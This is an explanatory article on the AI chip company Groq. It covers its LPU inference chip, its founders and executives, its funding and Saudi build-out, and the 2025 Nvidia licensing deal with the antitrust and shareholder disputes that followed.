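# Groq's leadership, from Jonathan Ross's founding to the Nvidia deal and after

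## Groq's chip, its founders and its executives, 2016 to 2025

Groq is a US company that designs chips for running AI models and sells access to them over the internet. It has no connection with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Two former Google engineers, Jonathan Ross and Douglas Wightman, founded Groq in 2016, and Ross led it for most of the next decade. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, licensed Groq's technology for about $20 billion and hired Ross and most of the engineers. The rest of Groq continued as a separate cloud company under new managers. The design of Groq's chip, which is very good at one job but expensive to deploy, shaped much of the company's history.

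### Inference and the LPU

That job is inference, in which a trained neural network turns a new input, such as a user's question, into an output. Developers first train the network by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The weights then stay fixed during inference. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares training to development and inference to production. It adds that a person is usually waiting for the result of inference, so response time tends to matter more than the total amount of work a chip gets through.

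Memory often limits the speed of inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to go through the model's weights again for each token. A GPU, the general-purpose AI chip on which Nvidia built its business, keeps the weights in separate memory beside the processor, and fetching them can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators compensate by grouping many requests into a batch, so that one pass through the weights serves all of them. Batching raises total output but does little for individual users, who may have to wait for the batch.

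Groq kept a model's weights on the chip itself, in a fast kind of memory called SRAM. In *Think Fast*, Abts, Ross and colleagues (2020) describe the first version, which Groq then called a tensor streaming processor and later renamed the Language Processing Unit, or LPU. It has 220 mebibytes of SRAM, or about 230 megabytes (MB), and they calculate that the chip can read this memory at roughly 55 tebibytes a second. A later survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), gives a higher speed of about 80 terabytes a second, which it describes as an order of magnitude faster than the memory used with recent GPUs.

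The other half of the design is fixed timing. While an ordinary processor runs, its caches keep data that the program may need again, and its arbiters determine which of two competing requests goes first. These devices help on average, but they make it hard to know how long any particular operation will take. Abts and colleagues removed them. Their compiler, the software that translates a model into machine instructions, works out beforehand the exact clock cycle on which every instruction will run and where every piece of data will be at that moment.

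They compare the result to an assembly line. The chip consists of vertical strips, each dedicated to memory, matrix multiplication, simpler arithmetic, or rearranging data. Data flow sideways across the strips while instructions travel up them, and each instruction must reach the same place as its data on the same cycle. To add two lists of numbers, for example, the compiler schedules two reads from memory so that both lists reach the arithmetic strip together, where they are added, and then schedules a write of the result further along. If one list would arrive early, the compiler inserts a pause of the exact length needed. So much depends on the compiler that Groq built it before the prototype hardware, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Groq Tensor Streaming Processor Delivers 1 PetaOPS of Compute*.

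The first chip processed 20,400 images a second on ResNet-50, a standard image-classification model. That was about four times as many as the GPUs and other accelerators with which Abts and colleagues compared it. The chip used a batch size of one, meaning it processed each image as it arrived, and it finished each in under 49 microseconds.

ResNet-50 fits on a single chip, but large language models are far too big to. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. At 230 MB per chip, the parameters alone fill a little over 300 chips. Real deployments need more, because the same memory also has to hold the program's instructions and the working data for each conversation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that serving Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama takes about 576 LPUs in nine racks. In return, each user gets around 300 tokens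 a second, roughly ten times the speed of an Nvidia H100 GPU.

Groq or its customer had to pay for hundreds of chips, plus the racks, power and networking around them, before a large model could produce any output. A second model of the same size needed a second set of racks. The hardware then needed enough traffic to earn back its cost. A company in this position needs a lot of capital early, however good its chip is.

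### Ross at Google and the credit for the TPU

Ross told Goldman (2024), in *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips*, that he left high school because he was bored. He said he studied at Hunter College and then New York University, where he took doctoral classes as an undergraduate, before dropping out again. According to the company directory Otta, he joined Google as a software engineer in 2011 and moved to hardware in 2013.

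Ross's reputation rests on the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, Google's own AI chip. Groq stated on its leadership page that he began the TPU as a "20% project", under the Google policy that let engineers spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas, and that he "designed and implemented the core elements" of the first chip. He then moved to the Rapid Eval team at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. The World Economic Forum's *Jonathan Ross* and other biographies use nearly the same words, but they all seem to draw on Ross and Groq, so they add little evidence.

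Jouppi and colleagues at Google give a different account. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. It therefore started "a high-priority project" to build an inference chip, and had one running in its data centres 15 months later. In the acknowledgements, they thank Luiz Barroso and James Laudon for helping to start the project, and they identify Norman Jouppi as its senior architect. Ross is among the paper's many authors, all but one of whom worked on the TPU. The names after the first four are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed.

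The same paper nonetheless provides strong evidence that Ross designed central parts of the chip, which supports a good part of his claim. It cites a handful of patent applications for details of the design, and Ross is the first-named inventor on four of them. Of those four, the application for the neural network processor itself also lists six colleagues, and Ross is the sole inventor on another, which covers fetching weights ahead of time.

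The 20% story is harder to check. Jouppi and colleagues do not mention it, but they recall that the project began on reprogrammable chips before moving to a custom one, and a side project could well have come before the official one. "One of the main designers" seems a fair description of Ross, but "the inventor", the phrase in a July 2026 podcast description on Podbean, is too strong.

The TPU also looks like the starting point for Groq's design. Like Groq's chip, it had predictable timing and a large, software-controlled on-chip memory, but that memory held only 28 mebibytes, and the weights were stored off the chip. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues tested. Groq's first chip had nearly eight times as much on-chip memory and kept the weights there.

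### The founding and the first chief executive

Ross left Google in September 2016 and has since given two reasons. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, became much stronger when it moved to TPUs, and Ross concluded that faster inference makes a model more capable. He also thought the idea was more likely to die inside Google than outside it, as he said in The Eric Ries Show's *Jonathan Ross*. His co-founder, Wightman, had been an engineer at Google X. SiliconANGLE's *Stealth AI chip maker founded by ex-Google engineers raises $10.3M* (2017) traced Groq's first funding to regulatory filings from late 2016.

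Ross was not Groq's CEO from the start, though his biographies suggest it by calling him "CEO and founder". In August 2017 a correction to *Groq, Secretive Start-Up Rooted in Google, Hires Top Xilinx Executive*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, described Wightman as "Groq's chief executive and one of its founders". Nothing from those years contradicts it.

The date of the handover is less certain. Otta lists Ross as chief technology officer at the founding and chief executive from 2018, which is plausible but rests on a directory entry. Sources also differ on when Wightman left. An April 2021 interview with Ross, reposted by PE Insights, puts his departure "more than two years" earlier, while the startup database Seedtable gives July 2019. By the time of the interview, Wightman had left and Ross was chief executive.

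Wightman had left Groq years before the Nvidia agreement. *AI chipmaker Groq confirms $650M raise* (2026), a TechCrunch story from June, says he stayed on after the agreement and became chief executive, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Jungco (2026), in *Groq Raises $650M to Expand AI Inference Cloud After Nvidia Deal*, noted that Groq's own announcement that month named Adam Winter as chief executive. Wightman kept a large shareholding. Liu (2026), in *We Almost Didn’t Do It*, a Forbes article, estimated it at about the same size as Ross's, which was around 9%.

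### From selling chips to GroqCloud

For its first seven years Groq was a hardware company. It hired eight of the first ten members of the TPU team, according to a CNBC report that Electronic Design cited, and in August 2017 it recruited Krishna Rangasayee, the head of sales at the chipmaker Xilinx, as chief operating officer. Adrian Mendes had that job by the time the first chip came out. Groq announced the chip's architecture in November 2019, claiming a quadrillion operations a second. In the 2021 interview Ross said Groq had 122 staff and customers in finance and autonomous driving, though he named none. A year later *Software-defined Hardware with Groq’s Tensor Streaming Processor* (Ling, 2022), a talk by one of Groq's software directors, still presented the chip and its software as the flagship product, aimed at large data-centre operators, governments, supercomputing centres and carmakers.

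Few of them bought it. In 2023 Groq took in $3 million and lost $88 million, according to Liu. In a July 2026 interview that The AI Corner summarised, Ross recalled that Groq once had three weeks of cash left, before it had a product. He rejected a list of layoffs and instead asked employees to swap salary for shares, using posters styled like war bond posters. Four in five agreed, and half of those cut their pay to the legal minimum wage, which gave the company two more months.

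He also recalled turning down two early chances to run language models, including an approach from the head of GitHub about code completion, because his engineers thought the chip could not do it. "I was a terrible leader", he said in an interview that month, estimating that he lost three to four years to his early mistakes, as Benzinga's *Groq Founder Jonathan Ross Says 'I Was a Terrible Leader'* (2026) reported. His recollections came after the very lucrative Nvidia deal and may be tidier than the events, but the 2023 accounts support the general picture.

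Groq began to attract wide attention in February 2024, when a developer posted a short video on X of the company's chatbot producing answers of several hundred words in under a second. Groq had put the chatbot on its website to show people how fast its chips could run openly available models. Ross was demonstrating it to Norwegian politicians and executives in Oslo when he noticed it slowing down as attention surged, according to Forbes' *Supercharging AI* (2024). He later called the episode "100% a game changer". Until then, Goldman remarked, one of the company's few newsworthy moments had been Ross's sarcastic cease-and-desist letter to Musk over the name Grok.

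Groq opened GroqCloud, its service for running models over the internet, in the same month. The change suited the chip because few customers would buy nine racks to try out one model, but thousands could share racks that Groq owned. It also moved the cost of the racks from customers to Groq.

By August 2024 some 300,000 developers were using the service. Most paid nothing, and Ross said Groq had opened paid access to only a little over 30 customers because it lacked capacity. *Groq Raises $750 Million as Inference Demand Surges*, a company release carried by AAP in September 2025, put the number of developers above two million. These counts are a better measure of interest than of income. Meanwhile, the hardware was ageing. Ross had said in April 2021 that a second-generation chip was on its way to production, but it had still not reached volume production by the time of the Nvidia agreement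 more than four years later.

### The executives in 2025

Sunny Madra, who became Groq's most important executive besides Ross, joined in March 2024 when Groq acquired his data-analytics startup, Definitive Intelligence. He had already founded and sold several companies, including Autonomic, which Ford bought. Madra took charge of GroqCloud, and by mid-2025 he was both president and chief operating officer, overseeing sales, operations and the supply chain.

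Igor Arsovski was Groq's chief architect and head of hardware. He had earlier led the custom physical design of the TPU at Google, according to The Org's *Igor Arsovski*. Claire Hart, the chief legal officer, had led legal teams at Google and held the same title at the games company Blizzard. Mohsen Moazami, the president of international business, had spent twelve years at Cisco, the last four in the leadership of its emerging-markets division, which was useful experience for a company whose largest customer was in Saudi Arabia. Groq also listed Ian Andrews as chief revenue officer, Chelsey Susin Kantor as chief marketing officer and Allison Hopkins as chief talent officer. Simon Edwards joined as chief financial officer in September 2025, three months before the Nvidia agreement.

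### Ross on inference and Nvidia

Ross's view of Nvidia changed in these years, while his view of inference stayed much the same. In an April 2021 statement, published in Design & Reuse's *Groq Closes $300 Million Fundraise*, he dismissed GPUs as "legacy architectures" that could not keep up no matter how much money anyone spent on them. He told PE Insights that latency, the delay before an answer, mattered as well as raw operations per second, and that he was looking for markets that GPUs did not serve.

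By August 2024 Ross was talking about taking a modest share of Nvidia's market. He told Goldman that Nvidia might not notice "how much of the pie we eat", but that Groq would feel full. He also insisted that Groq would earn back every dollar it spent on hardware, and contrasted this with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who he said did not care how much money he lost. In September 2025 he said that inference was "defining this era of AI". In March 2026 he told Liu that his stated goal inside the company had been to supply half of the world's inference.

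Late in 2025 Ross was trying to buy about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs for Groq's own data centres. His engineers had spent three or four months making GPUs work with Groq's chips, called LPUs, by dividing up the steps that produce each token. GPUs handled the steps limited by arithmetic, such as attention, in which the model relates each word to the ones before it, while LPUs handled those limited by memory speed, chiefly applying the trained weights. Ross compared GPUs to 18-wheel lorries and LPUs to delivery vans, and said a sensible logistics network would have both.

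## The investors, the board and the Saudi build-out

To pay for its racks of chips, Groq raised money from investors and, from 2024, looked to Saudi Arabia for a good deal more.

These backers had different rights. An investor buys shares, which rise or fall with the value of the company. A customer pays for chips or computing time and owns no part of the company, however large the order. Directors vote on major decisions, such as selling the company or replacing its chief executive. A big investor often appoints a director, but many shareholders have no one on the board, and an outside director may have invested nothing.

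### The funding rounds

The table lists Groq's main share sales before the Nvidia agreement.

| Date | Lead investor | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Social Capital | $10.3 million | Not announced |
| April 2021 | Tiger Global and D1 Capital | $300 million | Not announced |
| August 2024 | BlackRock | $640 million | $2.8 billion |
| September 2025 | Disruptive | $750 million | $6.9 billion |

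Social Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, backed Groq almost from the start. By February 2022 the company had raised $367 million, according to a release by Groq (2022). Excluding the 2021 round, Groq had raised about $67 million in its first four or five years, when it designed and produced its first chip.

Accounts differ slightly on who led the August 2024 round. Goldman named BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, while Deborah Sophia of Reuters named the investment arms of Cisco and Samsung as leads alongside it. The trade publication DCD listed those two as participants, along with the asset manager Neuberger Berman, the venture firm Type One Ventures and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

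The September 2025 round grew during negotiations. In July Groq was discussing raising $300 million to $500 million at a $6 billion valuation, according to Reuters' *AI chip startup Groq discusses $6 billion valuation, The Information reports* (2025). Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round* reported that the target then rose to about $600 million, with more than half coming from Disruptive, an investment firm run by Alex Davis. Groq eventually raised $750 million. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup Groq Raises $750 Million at $6.9 Billion Valuation* (2025) also named BlackRock, Neuberger Berman and Deutsche Telekom's investment arm as large contributors, and Samsung, Cisco, D1 and Altimeter as existing shareholders that invested again. The $6.9 billion valuation included the new cash, so the investors in this round together bought just under 11% of the company.

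Groq's announcement of the round listed two more existing investors, Infinitum and 1789 Capital. Donald Trump Jr., the US president's eldest son, is a partner at 1789 Capital, which owned part of Groq before the Nvidia agreement but does not appear among the funds with board seats.

Groq had sold about $1.75 billion of shares by the autumn of 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that shareholders did well out of the Nvidia agreement three months later, even though they kept their shares. A funding round in August 2026 valued what was left of the company at $3.5 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Valuation Drops from $6.9 Billion to $3.5 Billion*.

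### The board

Andy Rappaport, a former partner at the venture firm August Capital, joined Groq's small board in February 2021. Groq (2021) named two existing directors, Stuart Pann and Jay Zaveri, a partner at Social Capital. Groq next appointed Ford Tamer as a director and senior adviser. Tamer had run the chipmaker Inphi for nine years until Marvell bought it for more than $10 billion.

In February 2022 Groq added Raju Gulabani, who had built up the database business at Amazon Web Services, to its board. The directors were then Ross, Zaveri, Rappaport, Tamer and Gulabani, and Pann was no longer listed. Zaveri was the only director from a fund that had led a round. Tiger Global and D1 had led Groq's largest round up to then less than a year earlier, but neither had a partner on the board.

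By the time of the Nvidia agreement, the funds had more seats. In October 2026 two former stockholders sued Groq's directors and a former officer over the agreement in Delaware's Court of Chancery, as Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reported. According to their complaint, BlackRock, Social Capital, Infinitum and Disruptive all had representatives on the board. A complaint gives only the plaintiffs' side, but independent evidence supports most of this list. Zaveri's seat is on record from 2022. Disruptive and Infinitum both held seats in June 2026, when Davis was also chairman, according to The Next Web's *Groq’s $650M raise*. The evidence for BlackRock's seat is weaker, and it is unclear which of the outside directors from 2022 were still on the board in December 2025.

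Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, became a technical adviser to Groq in 2024, a role that gave him no vote.

### Aramco Digital and the Dammam data centre

Groq's Saudi business began with Aramco Digital, the technology subsidiary of the state-controlled oil company Aramco. In 2024 the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding at LEAP, Saudi Arabia's annual technology fair. Such a memorandum usually sets out what both sides intend to do without obliging either to spend money.

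That September Groq and Aramco Digital announced a partnership to build what they called the world's largest inference data centre. They set a target of billions of tokens a day by the end of the year, and hundreds of billions a day in 2025 (Groq, 2024). Aramco Digital would rent out the computing power through its online marketplace, nawat.

The companies' release gave no price for the project, but Ross said in an interview in Riyadh that it would cost "in the order of nine figures", meaning at least $100 million. Aramco would fund the centre and Groq would operate it. It would start with 19,000 LPUs and might later grow to 200,000, according to The Star's *Chip startup Groq backs Saudi AI ambitions* (2024).

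If one copy of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama takes about 576 LPUs, the centre's 19,000 chips could hold about 33 copies. Each copy can serve many users, and smaller models need fewer chips, but the first phase was still a regional data centre of moderate size.

Groq installed the hardware in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, in December 2024. The company said it brought the cluster online in eight days, while Ross wrote on LinkedIn that building it took 51 days. The shorter figure probably covers only the final installation. Mark Heaps, Groq's chief technology evangelist, had told DCD in November that cheap, plentiful electricity let the Saudis fund the project, and that the centre would do only inference, not training.

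Ross and Tareq Amin, who had led Aramco Digital when the partnership began, officially opened the centre at LEAP in February 2025. It had the planned 19,000 LPUs and was GroqCloud's second region worldwide, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia* (2025). The partners now called it the largest in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia to be global kingpin of AI grunt work* reported that they had quietly dropped the claim to the largest in the world.

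The Saudi build-out depended on permission from the US government, which controls exports of advanced AI chips. Groq said in February 2025 that it had the licences it needed to ship LPUs to Dammam, according to Reuters' *AI chip startup Groq secures $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia* (2025). The government does not normally publish such licences, and it is unclear how many chips Groq's licences covered or whether they extended to other Saudi sites.

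The licences looked valuable at the time because President Biden had imposed broad new limits on chip exports the month before, and Saudi buyers could not count on getting large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Any head start the licences gave Groq lasted less than a year. The Trump administration rescinded the limits in May 2025, and in November the Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as Fortune (2025) reported.

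### The $1.5 billion commitment

Groq made its largest Saudi announcement at the same fair on 10 February 2025, when it said it had secured a "$1.5 billion commitment" from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia. That was almost as much as Groq raised from all its share sales up to September 2025, so it matters what "commitment" meant.

A commitment is a stated intention to spend a certain amount, and it may or may not be backed by a contract. In a firm order, the buyer agrees to take a specific quantity at a specific price and usually owes something if it backs out. The seller books revenue only as it delivers the goods or services. In a share purchase, the buyer receives part of the company, and the company cannot count the money as revenue.

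The $1.5 billion was a commitment by a customer. Groq's *Saudi Arabia Announces $1.5 Billion Expansion to Fuel AI-powered Economy* (2025) describes it as money for "expanded delivery" of LPU infrastructure and mentions no shares, valuation or board seat. DCD called it an "investment", which is easy to misread as a purchase of shares. At Groq's most recent valuation, $1.5 billion of new shares would have given the Saudis about a third of the company, and the later funding rounds show no sign of such a holding.

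Part of the confusion comes from the setting, LEAP, where Saudi Arabia presented $14.9 billion of AI investments that year. The list from the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology includes sums that foreign companies promised to spend in the country, such as $500 million from Salesforce and $140 million from SambaNova, one of Groq's rivals. Groq, an American supplier, was instead to receive money from the Saudis.

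The firmness of the commitment is harder to judge. Sophia noted on the day that it lacked details of timing and location. Groq then told Reuters that the funds would arrive during 2025 and pay for expanding the Dammam centre. Accounts also differed on who the customer was. Groq named the Kingdom, Computer Weekly named Aramco, and Middle East AI News' *Groq seeks $500 million to fulfil Saudi orders* named Aramco Digital. The state controls all of them, but they are separate legal entities, and only one that had signed a contract would owe Groq anything.

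In July Groq was asking investors for several hundred million dollars to fulfil the Saudi deal, Reuters reported, citing The Information. This is the clearest evidence that the Saudis had not paid up front, since Groq would hardly have needed the money if it already had most of the $1.5 billion. Ian Andrews, Groq's chief revenue officer, also told Computer Weekly that the commitment came on top of what Groq itself had spent on the first Saudi cluster. That seems to conflict with Ross's statement that Aramco was funding the development, though Groq may have paid first and recovered the cost later. Groq made this less clear in May 2025 by describing the existing Dammam centre as part of the $1.5 billion.

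Andrews's rough estimate of "probably over 3.5 million LPUs" for the Saudi facility in 2025 is almost certainly wrong. That is more than 180 times the number at Dammam, and $1.5 billion spread over that many chips is about $430 each, with nothing left for racks, buildings or power. If the first 19,000 cost at least $100 million, as Ross suggested, they cost more than $5,000 each to install. At that rate, $1.5 billion would pay for fewer than 300,000, which is much closer to Ross's long-term figure of 200,000.

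### HUMAIN and the competition

In May 2025, on the eve of a visit by President Trump, Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN, a company meant to bring the state's AI investments together. It belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Amin, who had brought Groq to Dammam, moved from Aramco to run this much larger national programme, and HUMAIN chose Groq for its inference work, according to OODA Loop's *Saudi’s new AI firm picks US chipmaker Groq for inference*.

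Groq announced that it had become "an official inference provider" for HUMAIN. That description did not make Groq the exclusive provider, and HUMAIN soon made deals with other chip companies. Fortune reported a $10 billion project with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, to install 500 megawatts of computing within five years, and an agreement with Qualcomm for 200 megawatts starting in 2026. HUMAIN was also buying from Nvidia. GPUs can also train models, which Groq's chips were not built to do, so a country that wanted to develop its own AI could not have relied on Groq alone.

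The partnership did produce a working service. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone could download and run, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, and Groq and HUMAIN offered both from the first day (Groq, 2025). In Saudi Arabia the models ran on Groq's hardware in HUMAIN's own data centres, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia hosts first regional deployment of OpenAI models through HUMAIN-Groq partnership* (2025). Saudi organisations could therefore use them without sending data abroad, which Andrews had given as one of the main reasons for Saudi interest in Groq.

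### The 2025 revenue forecast

Groq's revenue forecasts had come to rely heavily on Saudi Arabia. Around the time of the Saudi commitment, Groq told investors to expect more than $2 billion of revenue in 2025. By July the forecast had fallen to just over $500 million, according to Techzine. Most or all of that was also to come from Saudi Arabia. Even the lower figure was far above the $3 million that Groq took in during 2023.

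A Groq spokesperson told The Information that the company had moved some of the revenue to 2026 because it lacked data-centre capacity. LPUs earn nothing until they are installed in a building with enough power and cooling, so a delay in the building delays the revenue, even if the chips are ready and the customer still wants them.

The timing of the Saudi deal was probably a large part of the problem. Industry sources cited by Business Korea thought the $1.5 billion supply deal had been delayed, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. TrendForce also cited The Information's finding that Saudi Arabia had begun importing Nvidia and AMD chips after the agreement with Groq, which increased competition for space in the region's data centres. These reports fit the spokesperson's explanation, though the sources who described a delay were anonymous and Groq did not publicly blame its Saudi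 customer.

The new forecasts were $1.2 billion for 2026 and $1.9 billion for 2027, so Groq now expected to take two more years to reach roughly the level it had first promised for 2025. Investors do not seem to have minded much, since they more than doubled the company's valuation in September. In October Ross met the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, to discuss AI and computing capacity, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Minister of communications Meets with Groq Founder and CEO* (2025). The two sides were evidently still planning together about ten weeks before Ross left for Nvidia.

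### The Saudi operation in 2026

The 19,000 LPUs at Dammam are the only Saudi installation whose size is well documented. The Groq hardware in HUMAIN's data centres may be the same machines, taken over by HUMAIN, which was set up to combine the state's AI projects. There is no good evidence that the site ever approached 200,000 chips, or that the Saudis spent the full $1.5 billion.

Groq kept GroqCloud after the Nvidia agreement, and seems to have kept the Saudi region too. In June 2026 Groq said it operated 13 data centres, including in the Middle East, and worked with local infrastructure companies to run them. The most likely arrangement is therefore the one Ross described in 2024, in which Groq operates the chips and a Saudi state company provides the site.

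## The December 2025 agreement with Nvidia and the disputes over it

On 24 December 2025, three months after its last funding round, Groq announced that it had granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Ross, Madra and other employees would join Nvidia to develop the technology. Groq would remain independent, with its finance chief, Simon Edwards, as chief executive, and GroqCloud would keep running. The announcement did not include a price.

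The same day, Alex Davis, whose firm had led the September round, told CNBC that Nvidia was buying Groq's assets for about $20 billion, which would have been by far Nvidia's largest purchase. Nvidia denied within hours that it had bought the company, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal looks a lot like an acquisition*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff in an email that "we are not acquiring Groq as a company", as Wccftech's *No, NVIDIA Isn’t Acquiring Groq* reported. He wrote that Nvidia was hiring talented people and licensing Groq's intellectual property, and that he planned to build Groq's low-latency processors into Nvidia's data-centre systems. The deal took the legal form Huang described, at about the price Davis gave.

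### What kind of deal it was

A company can get hold of another's technology in several ways, which differ in what the buyer ends up owning.

| Type of deal | What the buyer gets | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The company itself, usually through its shares, with its contracts and debts | No: Nvidia bought no shares |
| Asset purchase | Ownership of particular property, such as patents, equipment or contracts | Not on paper: Groq licensed its technology and kept its products and customers |
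| Exclusive licence | Permission to use technology that nobody else may use, often including the owner | No, according to both companies |
| Non-exclusive licence | Permission to use technology that the owner can still use and license to others | Yes, but it leaves out the staff |
| Licence-and-hire deal | A licence together with the startup's key staff, but no shares | Yes |

The best evidence for these answers is Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which confirms that Nvidia bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. Nvidia did not attach the contract, which could contain side terms that would make the licence less open than its name suggests, such as limits on which companies Groq may license next.

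Licence-and-hire deals were already common in AI. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, cites Amazon's agreement with the startup Adept AI as another example and notes that such deals are sometimes called "reverse acquihires". Nvidia had made a smaller one in September 2025, when it licensed technology for connecting AI chips from the startup Enfabrica and hired its chief executive.

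Nvidia's accounts make the Groq deal look more like an acquisition than its public statements do. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business above the value of its separately identifiable assets. Under US accounting rules, a buyer can record goodwill only when it acquires a business rather than a collection of assets. Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed technology. It valued the existing technology at $2.5 billion, or about 15% of the total.

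The $14.4 billion that Nvidia recorded as goodwill may include part of the technology's value as well as the staff's, because Nvidia valued the technology by estimating what it would cost to recreate, which can be far less than what it will earn. Accountants also use different tests from judges and antitrust agencies. Still, Nvidia told its shareholders that most of the price was for things other than the chip design as it stood in December 2025, and the staff were a large part of that.

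### The payments

Of the $20 billion, Nvidia agreed to pay Groq $17 billion for the licence, and about $3 billion went to the employees who moved, in Nvidia stock they could not sell immediately. 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by CNBC and the Financial Times, attributes this split to the court filings in the Delaware suit.

Nvidia's annual report supports the larger figure. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion, including interest, within a year. The report's note on Groq does not mention the $3 billion, probably because accountants treat stock as pay for future work if people must stay to earn it. Nvidia granted stock awards worth $9.4 billion in the financial year that ended a month after the deal, up from $7.8 billion the year before. That total could include $3 billion for Groq's staff, but Nvidia did not list their awards separately.

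Groq's shareholders were to receive their money in three instalments. Axios reported that about 85% would come up front and 10% in the middle of 2026, with the remainder at the end of the year. A shareholder due $1 million in total would therefore receive:

| Date | Payment |
|---|---|
| At once | $850,000 |
| Mid-2026 | $100,000 |
| End of 2026 | $50,000 |

If the payout was based on the $20 billion valuation, as Axios's sources said, the same shares would have been worth roughly $345,000 at the September valuation of $6.9 billion.

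Nvidia's payments don't quite match this schedule. The $13 billion it paid at closing was 76% of the fee, so Groq would have needed about $1.4 billion more to pass on 85% of $17 billion. Groq most likely held back some of the fee for tax. If it set aside 21%, the federal corporate rate, it would have had $13.4 billion to distribute, and the first instalment would have been $11.4 billion, which Nvidia's first payment covers. In that case, shareholders as a group received much less than the headline price.

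Employees' payouts depended on how many of their shares had vested, meaning that they had worked long enough to earn them. Those who moved to Nvidia got cash for their vested shares. Their unvested shares were replaced with Nvidia stock that would vest over time as long as they stayed there. Around 50 of those who moved got everything in cash without having to wait. Employees who stayed at Groq were also paid for their vested shares and received a stake in the continuing business. Groq waived the usual first-year waiting period for recent hires so that they would get something.

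The number of people who moved is less clear. Axios's sources said around 90% of Groq's employees were joining Nvidia. A South Korean article, *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전* (권, 2026), puts the number at about 150 to 200 engineers. These figures probably count different groups, since the first covers all staff and the second only engineers. If 200 people were 90% of the staff, Groq would have had only about 220 employees, which seems low for a company that had 122 in 2021 and had since built a cloud service and a large Saudi operation. The 90% figure was also an early estimate, from the week of the announcement. Nvidia has disclosed only that it hired "certain Groq employees".

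### The antitrust dispute

US law requires companies to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission before a large purchase of shares or assets, and then to wait while the agencies decide whether to investigate. The agencies have long treated exclusive licences, but not non-exclusive ones, as purchases of assets. A company that takes a non-exclusive licence can therefore pay and start work straight away. Nvidia had paid its $13 billion by 25 January.

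Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal challenged this in a letter to Huang on 19 March 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They argued that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" and asked whether it had chosen the deal's structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, what share of Groq's workforce it had hired, and who would own the LPU designs.

The senators' case depends on Groq having been a serious competitor. They wrote that Nvidia controlled about 90% of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs, but that the market for inference chips was more open. They cited Groq's claim that its chips used up to ten times less energy than GPUs, and an investor's statement that customers found them much faster and cheaper. Both sources had an interest in praising Groq. The letter's account of OpenAI is more telling. OpenAI had considered buying Groq's chips, but the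 talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to take three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

Nvidia could reply that Groq was tiny. Groq forecast just over $500 million in revenue for 2025, less than a quarter of 1% of Nvidia's $216 billion that financial year. Ross had also been trying to buy Nvidia GPUs to use alongside his own chips, so the two products were partly complements. But antitrust law also protects competition from small companies that might grow, and the $17 billion price suggests that Nvidia saw Groq as a threat or valued its technology highly.

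The senators also argued that the licence could harm competition even though it was open to everyone, because other companies would gain little from licensing Groq's designs once the people who could improve them worked for Nvidia. Chip designs age quickly, and Groq's first chip was already old. Nvidia's accounts support the senators' argument, since the company valued the workforce and future development so highly. However, Groq can still license its existing designs to any of Nvidia's rivals, and a rival with good engineers might be able to develop them. Groq itself seems to have moved closer to Nvidia. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Groq planned to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which are built on the licensed technology.

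The final step concerns motive, because a federal regulation tells the agencies to disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, and to look at the substance of the transaction. Nvidia had a plausible reason to want to avoid a review. Antitrust authorities had opposed its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, which it had to abandon in 2022, according to Techzine's *Nvidia pays Groq $20B without technically acquiring it*. Nvidia also had plausible reasons to prefer a licence regardless of any review. Huang wanted Groq's processors and engineers, and may have had no use for a small cloud business or its Saudi commitments. But Nvidia could also have left those behind in an ordinary asset purchase, which would have needed a review. The most useful evidence of motive would be internal emails and drafts of the contract, which the Justice Department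 can demand.

The Justice Department seems to have begun investigating before the senators wrote to Huang. It opened an inquiry shortly after the December announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The New York Times, which broke the story on 9 September, relied on two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia responded by calling Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Many inquiries of this kind end without an accusation.

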